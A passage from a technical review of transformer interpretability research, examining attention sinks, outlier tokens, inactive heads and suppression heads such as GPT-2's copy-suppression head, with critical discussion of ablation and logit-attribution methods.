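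Jiang and colleagues got a similar result without retraining. They found that a few neurons, ten in their setting for OpenCLIP, determine where the high-norm patches appear. By copying these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and setting them to zero everywhere else, they could move the outlier, and the attention moved with it. The same procedure on random neurons had no effect, even with equally high activations. When they set the neurons to zero at every position, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20 per cent. When they moved the activations to an extra token outside the image, accuracy stayed at 71.3 per cent, so the model depends on having an outlier, but it can be outside the image.

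It is less clear what the outlier does for the model. The extra token starts as a row of zeros, yet in DINOv2 a classifier using it reaches 84.5 per cent on ImageNet, the same as for an original outlier and well above the 73.3 per cent for a central patch. This is consistent with the token storing information about the image. But Jiang and colleagues also write that a bias in the attention layers can replace the outlier, and a fixed bias can't hold information about a particular image. They add that, according to Darcet and colleagues, outliers in OpenCLIP may lie in directions that the value matrix maps to zero. A head could then attend to them heavily and read almost nothing. A test on a DINOv2 model with four trained registers gave an intermediate result. One token built from the registers' largest entries reproduced most of their combined contribution to the other tokens (cosine similarity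 0.834, where 1 means the same direction), so the registers may do more than hold large values.

Another of their experiments indicates that a patch loses much of its own content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP can misclassify an object if someone has written the name of a different object on it. Moving the outliers onto the written word cut the success rate of this trick from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent, about as much as painting over the word did (7.6 per cent). So when a head attends to an outlier in the grass behind a puppy, it probably isn't picking up much information about the grass.

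In this literature, "suppression" often refers to a change researchers make to a model, rather than to something an attention head does. *Vision Transformers with Self-Distilled Registers* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds registers to existing encoders, and *SiNGER* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses an adapter to reduce the norms of outlier tokens before a smaller model learns from them.

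### Removing outliers from LLaVA

Outliers can form in LLaVA's image encoder and again in its language model, where Kang and colleagues saw massive activations emerge in layer 2. These sinks lie in the background slightly more often than image tokens do overall. On one set of photographs, 90.5 per cent of the sinks were there, compared with 82.9 per cent of all image tokens.

To test whether LLaVA uses the image sinks, Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them and asked the model whether given objects were in a picture. Performance hardly changed, but it dropped clearly when they blocked the same number of random image tokens. They show both results only in a chart. As they acknowledge, they drew new random tokens at every layer, so the comparison blocked many different tokens across the network, which may exaggerate the contrast.

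Their other measurement, which doesn't have this problem, follows Kobayashi and colleagues in multiplying each attention weight by the length of the projected value. Image sinks contributed significantly less than other image tokens despite their high weights, so their projected values must be very short.

The sinks still matter as places to put attention. Kang and colleagues also moved 60 per cent of the attention weight on all sinks, including those in the text, to the non-sink image tokens. Doing this only in heads that already attended to image content improved LLaVA's scores, for instance from 31.1 to 33.7 on MM-Vet, a test of general visual conversation. When they did it in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored 0.0 on all three tests, because heads that had been adding very little then wrote image content into the residual stream. This is consistent with the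 blocking experiment, which left the text sinks in place.

Neo and colleagues replaced some image tokens with an average token before passing the image tokens to the language model, and counted how many correct identifications of an object became wrong. They did this for outliers, which they call register tokens, for tokens covering the object, and for random tokens. The table gives the percentages for LLaVA 1.5.

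| Tokens replaced (average number) | Object missing from description | Wrong on "Is there a …?" | Wrong on a specific question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register tokens (3.1) | 5.13 | 0.00 | 3.33 |
| Random tokens (5) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.11 |
| Object tokens (12.6) | 33.33 | 15.38 | 33.33 |
| Object tokens and their neighbours (33.4) | 71.79 | 51.28 | 86.67 |
| Random tokens (40) | 2.44 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

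Because there are so few register tokens, the fair comparison is with five random tokens. The difference is small, and may be smaller than it looks. In the first two columns, every figure for register and object tokens is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests that the figures come from about 39 images. If so, 5.13 per cent represents two images. In LLaVA-Phi, a related model, replacing the register tokens spoiled 7.63 per cent of descriptions, against 3.68 per cent for five random tokens.

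The object tokens clearly matter far more. But Neo and colleagues kept only pictures in which the model failed to identify the object once they had covered it with noise. This sensibly excluded guesses from context, but it also excluded pictures in which global information would have been enough to identify the object. Their result shows that LLaVA finds small objects through the object's own patches. It is weaker evidence about whether LLaVA uses register tokens for other questions.

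Jiang and colleagues tested a broader range of questions on a LLaVA model built on Llama 3. They moved the encoder's outliers to an extra token and didn't pass that token to the language model. The average score over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no benchmark moved by more than 0.8 points. The language model could therefore answer these questions about as well without whatever global information the outliers had held. The change also made the language model's attention maps cleaner.

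### Heads that add almost nothing

If sinks allow a head to do nothing, heads that attend to them should be removable. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025), using 14 language models from three families. They compared 12 ways of scoring heads as inactive, including the average attention weight on the first token and the average length of the head's output. For each input, they set the least active heads to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

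When the researchers used attention to the first token to choose which heads to zero, they could zero 4.61 per cent of heads on average and keep accuracy within 1 per cent of the original. With the best of the other scores for each model, they could zero 12.18 per cent. Output length relative to other heads in the same layer was the best score for eight of the 14 models. The gap varied widely between models. At one extreme, in a version of OLMo 2, they could zero 19.54 per cent of heads with the best other score and 1.46 per cent with first-token attention. At the other, in Qwen2.5-14B, first-token attention did better, at 11.04 per cent against 9.88 per cent. The 12.18 per cent average is slightly too high because the researchers picked the best of eleven scores on the same test. They also chose the heads afresh for each input, so the result doesn't show that an eighth of a model's heads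 could be deleted permanently.

Output length and attention to the first token mostly select different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set the threshold for each score so that it selected about a tenth of the heads. Fewer than 19 per cent of the heads selected by output length were also among those that attended most to the first token, compared with about 10 per cent expected by chance. A head that attends mostly to the first token can still produce a large output if the rest of its attention falls on tokens with long value vectors, and a head that spreads its attention over several tokens with short value vectors produces very little output.

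A head may also be inactive only on some inputs. Guo and colleagues (2024) found that removing one head from Llama 2 did not hurt the model's performance on Wikipedia text but had a different effect on computer code. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues extend this work.

In the BLOOM language models, 31 to 44 per cent of heads put more than half their attention on the first token. Schallon, an independent researcher, argues that these heads are broken rather than redundant. He blames ALiBi, BLOOM's method of encoding position, which lowers each attention score in proportion to distance, at a different rate for each head. He says the heads with the steepest penalties collapse, but the collapsed heads are mostly the later ones, which have the gentler penalties under his own formula. In a model with 16 heads per layer, the rate is about 0.71 for the first head and 0.0039 for the last. Over 500 tokens,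 that lowers the first head's score by over 350 and the last head's by about 2, so the later heads can still attend to the first token from a distance.

He then reset the collapsed heads of one model and retrained them, which raised the number of heads counted as healthy from 242 to 379 out of 384. But "healthy" here means little more than attending elsewhere. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 16.99 to 15.10 on the retraining text but rose from 21.45 to 28.76 on other prompts. A version retrained on general web text improved on unseen web text but also got worse on the prompts. Retraining can evidently put inactive heads to use, but these results don't show that their inactivity hurt the original model's performance.

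### Competing readings of an attention map

A head that attends to outlier patches may be inactive, adding a constant, or reading global information. A head that attends away from them may be filtering out harmful content or just processing the other patches. Several of these cases can produce the same attention map, but they differ in the lengths of the projected values and of the output.

| Attention to outliers | Reading | Projected value of the outlier | Output of the head |
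|---|---|---|---|
| High | Switched off | Near zero | Short |
| High | Adding a constant | Ordinary length, same for every picture | Ordinary length, much the same for every picture |
| High | Reading global information | Ordinary or long, varies with the picture | Ordinary or long, varies with the picture |
| Low | Filtering | Long | Comes from other patches; more attention to the outlier would change its content |
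| Low | Simply active | Near zero | Comes from other patches; more attention to the outlier would only shorten it |

The length of a value vector isn't enough to distinguish a constant from global information, since that requires comparing values across pictures. Lengths also have to be compared between heads in the same layer, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a value of length 1 can be the longest in a model's first layer and the shortest in its last.

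The evidence from LLaVA suggests that heads that attend to image sinks are switched off, and that heads that don't are simply active. The sinks have short projected values, so a head has little to filter out. Kang and colleagues also selected heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that put at least 0.2 of their attention on the image and most of that on non-sink tokens. Blocking these heads' attention to the image hurt performance more than doing the same to random heads, and doing it to the unselected heads made little difference. The selection partly explains this result, because the chosen heads had more attention on the image to lose. Still, the result suggests that some of the heads Golovanevsky and colleagues label as outlier suppressors in the same model may just take in information from the image.

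The question is open for BLIP, because Golovanevsky and colleagues don't report the lengths of projected values or head outputs. If BLIP's outliers resemble those in DINOv2, they hold global information at the encoder's output, which the cross-attention heads read. L5.H3 attends strongly to outliers in photographs of objects, but it probably isn't switched off on those images, because patching its output would have no effect if that output were near zero or constant. L0.H11 can be a filter only if the projected values of BLIP's outliers are long enough that attending to them would noticeably change the head's output.

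## What a head writes: evidence from weights and output attribution

The length of a head's output shows whether the head is doing much, but not whether it makes a given word more or less likely. To find that out, researchers compare the output with the unembedding vectors of particular words. The clearest known cases of suppression come from this kind of work on language models. In those cases, the head attends to the word it suppresses.

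### Direct logit attribution

Researchers call a component's own contribution to a word's logit its direct logit attribution. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, gives a version that includes the model's final normalisation. Applied to a head that reads from position $j$ while the model predicts from position $n$, it is

$$\phi_j(w) = a_{nj}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot\frac{\gamma\odot(u_w-\bar u)}{\rho}$$

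The first part is the attention weight times the projected value, as before. In the second part, $\rho$ is the length of the final residual vector, $\gamma$ is a learned scaling factor for each of its entries, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Subtracting the average unembedding vector $\bar u$ compares the logit of the word $w$ with the average logit, so raising every logit equally adds nothing to $\phi_j(w)$. The head's total is the sum of $\phi_j(w)$ over all source positions, and a negative total means that the head lowers the word's logit relative to the average.

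*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) shows why attention weights can't replace this calculation. Two heads attend to "Eiffel Tower" in a passage where the right answer is the name "Yuki". One has an attention weight of 0.30 and adds nothing to the score for "Yuki", while the other has a weight of only 0.08 and adds 1.3.

They also tested whether attribution identifies important heads better than attention does. In the language model Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by attribution reduced the model's score on questions about a long text from 0.401 to zero. Disabling the top 50 by attention, ranked in otherwise the same way, reduced it to 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, however, the score was lower after disabling the top 20 heads by attention (0.118) than after disabling the top 20 by attribution (0.369).

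Direct logit attribution doesn't measure how later heads and feed-forward blocks use a head's output. It therefore can't be used for BLIP's cross-attention heads, though it can for the heads in LLaVA's language model.

The omission can also make heads look like suppressors when they are not. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied a small four-layer language model. Six of the eight heads in its third layer almost completely cancel the output of L0H2, a first-layer head, by writing the reverse vector. To check that these six heads respond to L0H2, the researchers removed its output from their value inputs. About 91 per cent of L0H2's vector then survived the third layer's attention heads, compared with 12 per cent normally.

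L0H2's vector happens to point towards a few words, including "bottom". The model correctly continues "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and direct logit attribution attributes part of this prediction to L0H2. But it attributes about as much to L0H2 when the head's input comes from unrelated text, so the head isn't using the sentence to predict the word. By the same measure, the later heads that cancel L0H2's vector would seem to suppress "bottom", when they are only removing what L0H2 wrote. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions on varied prompts and adding activation patching, which also captures indirect effects.

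Negative attributions are common. Oskin split 18 models into single neurons and single channels of attention heads, and added up all the contributions against the word each model predicted. The median total was about seven times the net contribution in favour of the word. One negative score is therefore weak evidence of a head's function. To show that a head suppresses something, researchers need to show that it lowers the score of a predictable target across many texts, for a reason they can trace.

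### Copy suppression in GPT-2 Small

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, make that case for head L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. One of their examples begins "All's fair in love and" and should continue with "war".

1. Earlier layers predict "love", copying a word that is already in the text. When the residual stream at "and" reaches layer 10, it contains a component in the direction of the unembedding vector for "love".
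2. L10H7 computes a query from this residual stream. The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head gives that position a large attention weight.
3. The projected value of "love" points away from the unembedding vector for "love". The head adds it to the residual stream at "and", which lowers the logit of "love" and leaves more probability for "war".

L10H7 is a real head that behaves like the invented one, which attended to the dog and wrote against it. A search for low attention would miss both heads.

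McDougall and colleagues first checked for these steps in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's training data. They used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model to see what it would predict at that point. From the 5 per cent of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, they drew a sample and counted a case as copy suppression if one word met three conditions:

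- it was among the ten words the model favoured most just before the head;
- it was one of the two tokens the head attended to most;
- it was among the ten words whose logits the head lowered most.

This was true of 80 per cent of the sample. The result covers the top 5 per cent of predictions, which account for half of the head's total benefit to the model, but it doesn't show what the head does in the other 95 per cent.

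### Testing the weights

A head's weight matrices are the same for every text, so one can also use them to calculate how the head would treat each word in the vocabulary. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head writes and where it attends separately.

Multiplying each token's vector by the head's value and output matrices, and then by the unembedding matrix, gives a table with one row and one column for each of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens. Each column shows how much the head would raise or lower every token's logit if it attended only to that column's token. The vectors are taken after the first feed-forward block, because GPT-2 Small mostly works with this processed form. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the ten were chosen at random.

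The exceptions include many function words such as "of", "the" and "their". The result also holds fairly well in real text. When a token received more than a tenth of the head's attention, it was among the ten most suppressed tokens 78.24 per cent of the time. The head often suppressed a closely related token even more, such as "prison" when it attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head suppresses a word together with its variants.

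A similar test of where the head attends used the unembedding vector of a predicted token as the query and compared it with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary. The token's own key had the highest score 95.72 per cent of the time.

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode input words and to score output words, so a head that attended to earlier copies of the *current* word might also pass this test. McDougall and colleagues repeated the test with the processed form of a word as the query, the form in which the current word would appear, and the matches were much weaker. This is good evidence that the head's query at "and" matches the word the model is about to output, rather than another "and".

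### What the 76.9 per cent measures

To find out how much of L10H7's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They split its output by source token and made two changes:

- They kept a source token's contribution only if the token was among the 5 per cent of source tokens that the model predicted most strongly at that point. They replaced the contributions of all the others with averages.
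- From each contribution they kept, they retained only the part that writes directly against the source token.

For "All's fair in love and", this leaves little more than the push against "love". They then compared the model's predictions with those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. As a baseline, they replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average:

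$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}}$$

The result was 76.9 per cent, meaning that reducing the head to copy suppression changed the model's predictions 23.1 per cent as much as removing its direct effect did. The figure doesn't measure the share of texts in which the head suppresses copying. In the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most, the result was 88.1 per cent.

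Restricting the baseline to the direct effect is reasonable for this head because removing its direct effect raised average loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 0.0102, while removing its indirect effects raised it by only 0.0016.

The percentage depends a good deal on the measure. The stripped-down head preserved 82 per cent of the original head's average effect on loss, but only 45 per cent when the researchers counted every change in loss as positive, so that improvements and harms couldn't cancel. Part of the difference comes from rare words. If the correct next word has a very small probability, the head can change the loss noticeably while hardly changing the overall distribution.

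The same kind of stripping also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, which is a further reason for caution. L10H7 had the highest score, so the test does distinguish it, but 76.9 per cent is less impressive when other heads exceed 50. I'd rely more on the agreement between this result and the analysis of the weights, which doesn't have this problem.

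### The unexplained part of the query

In the stripping experiment, McDougall and colleagues preserved 95.2 per cent of the effect when they applied only the first change, which selects the source tokens. This shows that the words the head suppresses are nearly always words the model was predicting. How the head finds those words is still untested, because the experiment kept the head's real attention weights for the strongly predicted words instead of checking whether the proposed mechanism can produce them.

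In the simplest version of the theory, the head finds "love" through the part of the residual stream that points along the unembedding vector for "love". McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention weights from that part alone and preserved only 25 per cent of the effect. They raised this to 61 per cent by including related words, such as plurals and capitalised forms, and fitting two parameters for every token in the vocabulary. The remaining failures mostly involved capitalised words, which the real head attends to more than the theory predicts.

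Something else in the query must therefore matter, and McDougall and colleagues don't know what it represents. It seems to come from the same earlier heads that predict the word, and it tends to matter most where the unembedding part does too, so the head probably doesn't have an unrelated reason for attending to these words. Still, what L10H7 writes is considerably better understood than what determines where it attends.

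GPT-2 Small has a second strong copy suppressor, L11H10, one layer after L10H7. L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already lowered its score, because the model then predicts that word less strongly. Up to half of L10H7's small indirect effect on loss passes through L11H10.

### Heads that lower the right answer

Copy suppression also explained a puzzling result from Kevin Wang and colleagues, who had studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary hands someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to supply the missing name, "John". The researchers found "name mover" heads, which attend to "John" and raise its score, and "negative name mover" heads, which attend to "John" and lower it. Judged on this task alone, the negative heads seem to serve no purpose, since "John" is the correct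 answer.

L10H7 and L11H10 are two of these negative heads. According to McDougall and colleagues, they suppress copying here just as they do in ordinary text. The name movers predict a word that is already in the sentence, and the two heads then attend to that word and lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer.

If this account is right, the negative heads should attend less to "John" when they no longer receive the name movers' prediction. McDougall and colleagues tested this by replacing the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences that use other names. The heads then attended to "John" and "Mary" almost equally, with a difference in attention weight of 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. Removing the name movers therefore also removes the suppression they trigger, so copy suppression is one source of self-repair.

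The same idea applies to "anti-induction" heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues identified in repeated sequences of random tokens. An ordinary induction head predicts that whatever followed a token the first time will follow it again, and an anti-induction head lowers the score of that continuation. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that did this also tended to lower the score of "John" in sentences about John and Mary. Someone who studied only one of these tasks would probably describe the heads' role much too narrowly.

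Whether such a head helps depends on which word is correct. In sentences of the same type, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces heads in three other models that help the model answer correctly by lowering the score of the repeated name ("Mary" in this example).

### How lowering the right answer can improve prediction

A model's training loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that word. Confident mistakes are therefore very costly, while extra confidence in a correct prediction gains little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a copied word a probability of 0.95 whenever it sees a certain kind of context, and gives 0.05 to the only alternative. In fact the copied word is right 80 per cent of the time. The average loss is

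$$-(0.8\ln 0.95 + 0.2\ln 0.05) \approx 0.64$$

Now a head lowers the copied word's logit by about 1.56, which reduces its probability to 0.80. The average loss becomes

$$-(0.8\ln 0.80 + 0.2\ln 0.20) \approx 0.50$$

The head makes the correct word less likely in four cases out of five, yet the model predicts better on average. A test set limited to sentences where copying is correct would show only the harm.

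L10H7 behaves somewhat like this. McDougall and colleagues found almost as many predictions in OpenWebText where it did harm as where it helped, although its average effect was beneficial. It also spreads the model's probability over more words and makes the model less overconfident, whereas most heads do the reverse. (The paper also says that removing the head leaves the model underconfident, which is the opposite of what this measurement implies.)

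These benefits don't show why the head developed. McDougall and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: to reduce overconfidence, to correct earlier heads that copy too readily, or to stop the model repeating the current word, which is a risk because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both input and output. They note that the head's role in the finished model may differ from its role when it first formed.

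### Sudoku heads that rule out digits

In copy suppression, a head lowers the score of a word because the model was about to output it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) reports heads that lower the scores of Sudoku moves that break a rule. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained a transformer with eight layers of eight heads on the solutions of 2.7 million puzzles, written out step by step. Each token names a cell and a digit, for example a 9 in row 3, column 5. The model solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

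At the marker that ends the list of given digits, many heads in the middle layers attend mainly to one 3-by-3 box or to three neighbouring rows or columns. Direct logit attribution showed that if a column already contains a 9, a head that covers that column lowers the logit of a 9 in all of the column's cells. If the column has no 9 yet, the head raises those logits.

A head of this type therefore lowers the scores of other tokens as well as the one it attends to. After reading a 9 in row 3, it lowers the score for a 9 in row 7 of the same column. Similarities between unembedding vectors may make this easier. Tokens that share a digit and a row, for instance, have somewhat similar unembedding vectors, so a vector that lowers the score of one will tend to lower the scores of the others.

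Because attribution doesn't account for later layers, Kniazev and Fijalkow also took three heads one at a time and replaced each head's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. They measured how the logits of illegal placements changed in the head's own region and in another region of the same type. Layers and heads are numbered from one here.

| Head | Region it covers | Change for illegal placements there | Change in the other region |
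|---|---|---|---|
| L4H6 | Columns 4–6 | +1.43 | −0.17 |
| L5H8 | Rows 7–9 | +1.69 | −0.22 |
| L6H3 | Central box | +0.94 | −0.11 |

A logit rise of 1.69 multiplies the odds of an illegal placement by about 5.4 relative to a token whose logit doesn't change. Because the researchers used an average output, the rise doesn't include any constant bias against certain placements.

The table gives no figures for legal placements, so one can't tell from the ablation alone whether the heads rule out particular digits or suppress everything in their region. The attribution results favour the first reading, since the heads raise the scores of digits that are still missing. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, their agreement makes this a strong case of suppression, although Kniazev and Fijalkow ablated only three heads in one specialised model. They also don't explain how the heads' query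 and key weights produce the attention patterns.

### A head that avoids the same word

GPT-2 Small also has a head, L1H5, that gives little attention from a word to itself or its repeats, and here the query and key weights do offer an explanation. The head attends to other words of the same category, such as from "dog" to "cat" or "horse", and from "red" to "green" or "blue". If the text contains no other word from the category, it attends to the start-of-text token, a typical attention sink.

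The position of the words makes almost no difference. The head's attention depends on the token embeddings and the first feed-forward block, so one can calculate the score between any two words from the weights. Let $x$ be the processed vector of a word, and let $W$ be the query matrix times the transpose of the key matrix. The score of a word with itself is $xWx^\top$. Only the symmetric part of $W$ affects this, and one can split that part into directions $p_i$, each with a strength (eigenvalue) $\lambda_i$:

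$$xWx^\top = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)^2$$

The squares can't be negative, so every direction with a negative eigenvalue lowers a word's score with itself. Such a direction can still raise the score between two different words if their components along it have opposite signs.

An invented example with two directions shows how this produces the pattern. The first direction stands for "animal" and has eigenvalue +1. The second separates one animal from another and has eigenvalue −1. If "dog" is (1, 0.5) and "horse" is (1, −0.5), the score of "dog" with "horse" is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and the score of "dog" with itself is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, so the head scores a similar word higher than an identical one.

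In L1H5, 33 of the 64 eigenvalues examined are negative. An arbitrary matrix would also have about half of its eigenvalues below zero, so this count means little by itself. Changing the negative eigenvalues is more informative. Shrinking them to zero or reversing their sign makes words attend to themselves, and enlarging them makes words avoid themselves more strongly. The formula guarantees that each word's score with itself will move in this direction. The head also continues to group words by category, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

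This evidence shows where L1H5 attends, but not whether it raises or lowers the score of "dog". The head is so early in the model that most of its effect probably passes through later layers. L1H5 attends away from a repeated word, with no evidence that it lowers the word's score, whereas L10H7 attends to a repeated word and lowers its score.

### Telling a model to avoid a concept

One might expect a model to look away from a concept that its user has told it to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, compared instructions such as "Do not mention white bear" with instructions to include the white bear, using 17 concepts and the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged over all heads, attention to the concept's words was slightly lower when the model had to avoid it, at about 0.010 against 0.012. (The main text gives the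 lower figure as 0.001, which doesn't fit the reported difference of 0.002.)

This small drop may have nothing to do with the forbidden concept. As a control, Ramnauth and Scassellati told the model to avoid something unrelated, such as flowers, and again measured attention to the original concept's words. Average attention to those words didn't differ significantly between the two prohibitions (p = 0.55), but with only seven pairs of prompts, the control could easily have missed a real difference.

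Some heads attended *more* to the concept when the instruction prohibited it, with the largest increase (0.068) in head L14H4. This might be the first half of a mechanism like copy suppression, in which a head must attend to a word before it can lower that word's probability. But the wording of the instructions could also explain the increase, because the forbidden words come at the end of "Do not mention white bear" and earlier in the instruction to include them. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't measure what L14H4 writes or disable it, so its role in avoiding the concept is unknown.

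## Removing heads: evidence from ablation

Direct logit attribution measures only what a head adds directly to a word's score. Researchers test whether the model would give the word a higher score without the head by removing the head and running the model again, a method called ablation. The result depends on what they put in the head's place, how later layers change in response and how many heads they remove at once. Even a clear improvement after removal has several possible explanations.

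### What takes the head's place

| Method | What replaces the head's output | What the change in the answer measures | How it can be abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing | Everything the head adds, including any constant | Later layers lose a constant they normally receive |
| Mean ablation | The head's average output over many inputs | How far the head's response to this input differs from its usual one | The average may be an output the head never produces |
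| Resample ablation | The head's output on another input | The difference between the two inputs | The output is real but may conflict with the rest of the network |
| Attention knockout | The head's output without certain source positions | Whether the head needs to read from those positions | The remaining attention weights grow |

Resample ablation is activation patching that puts values from another input into the clean run. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched in the opposite direction.

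Each method can harm a model for two reasons. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate the loss of useful information from the "noise" that a replacement adds by taking the network outside its normal range. A simple calculation shows how the second effect can differ between methods. Let $z$ be one number in a head's output, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across inputs. The average squared distance between the original and its replacement is

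$$\text{zero: } \sigma^2+\mu^2 \qquad \text{mean: } \sigma^2 \qquad \text{resample: } 2\sigma^2$$

if the resampled value comes from an unrelated input of the same kind. By this measure, mean ablation disturbs the model least, and zero ablation is nearly as mild when the average is close to zero.

Pochinkov and colleagues found a similar order when they replaced random halves of the numbers that attention heads compute before the output matrix. In the language model Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1 per cent to 49.7 with mean ablation, 48.0 with zero ablation and between 17.9 and 27.0 with resampling. But the resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so this doesn't show that resampling from a closely matched prompt is equally harmful. In an image classifier, mean and zero ablation both reduced accuracy from 80.3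 per cent to 48.7. All these replacements were spread across many heads, so the figures don't show the effect of removing one whole head.

Attention knockout keeps the head but stops it from reading certain positions. The experimenter sets the query-key scores for those positions to minus infinity, which makes their attention weights zero, and softmax scales up the other weights so that they sum to 1. If a LLaVA head had 0.6 of its attention on the image, blocking the image multiplies every text weight by 2.5, so the head also writes more text content than before. In BLIP's cross-attention, an experimenter can't block the whole image because the head has nothing else to attend to. Blocking only the outlier patches is possible, but it redirects the head to other patches and doesn't switch it off.

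### Writers and cancellers in Pythia

*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) reports groups of heads whose removal makes a model favour the right answer. The models had to infer a rule from four examples. In the prompt "3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,", the correct next label is A because the hidden rule gives A when the two numbers add up to more than 7. Wang tested "hierarchical" rules, which compare the numbers with a threshold or with each other, and "modular" rules, which depend on whether their sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Testing both types on three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, gave six settings.

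These heads are candidates for function-vector heads, whose averaged outputs can make a model perform a task when inserted into another prompt. Wang chose and tested the candidates in stages.

1. On 192 prompts, Wang used direct logit attribution to measure how far each head favours the correct label over the wrong one, and subtracted the head's average score when the example labels were shuffled. Wang kept the heads that passed a significance test and added those with the largest raw scores in either direction. This gave 20 to 30 candidates per setting.
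2. Wang then made 200 pairs of prompts with the same query but different rules. For each candidate, Wang patched the head's contribution along its direct path to the answer and measured how much of the difference between the two prompts this restored.
3. Heads with a significant positive effect of at least 5 per cent became "writers", and those with a significant negative effect of at least 5 per cent became "cancellers".
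4. Wang fixed these groups and removed them from the models on 500 new prompts per setting.

In the second stage, let $R$ be the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, with the labels kept in the same order within a pair. The head's score is

$$d_h = \text{average of } \frac{R_{\text{patched}}-R_{\text{corrupt}}}{R_{\text{clean}}-R_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

over the 96 to 121 pairs in which changing the rule moved $R$ by more than 0.5. A head that lowers the score of whichever label the examples support gets a negative $d_h$, and this procedure keeps it. The procedure that Golovanevsky and colleagues describe would drop it.

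Wang assigned the writer role 54 times and the canceller role 27 times across the six settings, counting a head twice if it qualified on both tasks. The table shows how much $R$ changed on average on the new prompts when Wang set each group's output to zero, and how removing cancellers affected accuracy.

| Setting | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
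|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in every setting, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the 410M model with hierarchical rules, removing the writers cut the odds of the correct label by about a fifth (−0.25 in natural-log units), and removing the cancellers raised them by about a third (+0.29). Removing all 14 heads left the average unchanged, so testing them only together would suggest they have no effect.

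That exact zero depends on the method. With mean ablation, the joint effect in the same setting was −0.17, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Zero ablation on five other samples of 500 prompts gave joint effects between −0.05 and −0.07. More importantly, the two groups still had opposite effects every time.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the models barely manage the task and the two labels are probably not equally common. If Wang drew the numbers and rules evenly, a model that always gave the more common label would be right about 61 per cent of the time on the hierarchical task and 71 per cent on the modular one. With its cancellers removed, only the 1.4B model on the hierarchical task clearly beats that baseline. Some of the gain could therefore come from a stronger preference for the more common label.

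Another of Wang's results suggests the same thing. Replacing the *writers* with their averages on the modular task made $R$ worse but raised accuracy by 4.0 to 8.8 points. A model would behave this way if it had lost information about the rule and fell back on the common label.

The change in $R$ under mean ablation is better evidence for suppression, because the averages preserve any constant preference that the heads add for one label. Removing the cancellers this way improved $R$ by 0.09 to 0.29 nats in all six settings. Accuracy rose in five of them and fell by 0.2 points in the sixth.

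### The same attention with different values

Wang's cancellers give the example labels 9 to 17 percentage points less attention than the writers, which give them 34 to 52 per cent. The cancellers attend more to the comma and space before the answer. From the attention alone, one might conclude that they work by attending less to the examples.

Splitting each head's output by source position, however, shows that in 20 of the 27 canceller assignments, the examples and the query contribute more to the label scores than the start-of-text token and the punctuation do. In the 410M model's L11.H4, the head with the most negative average attribution, almost all of the push against the correct label comes from the example labels.

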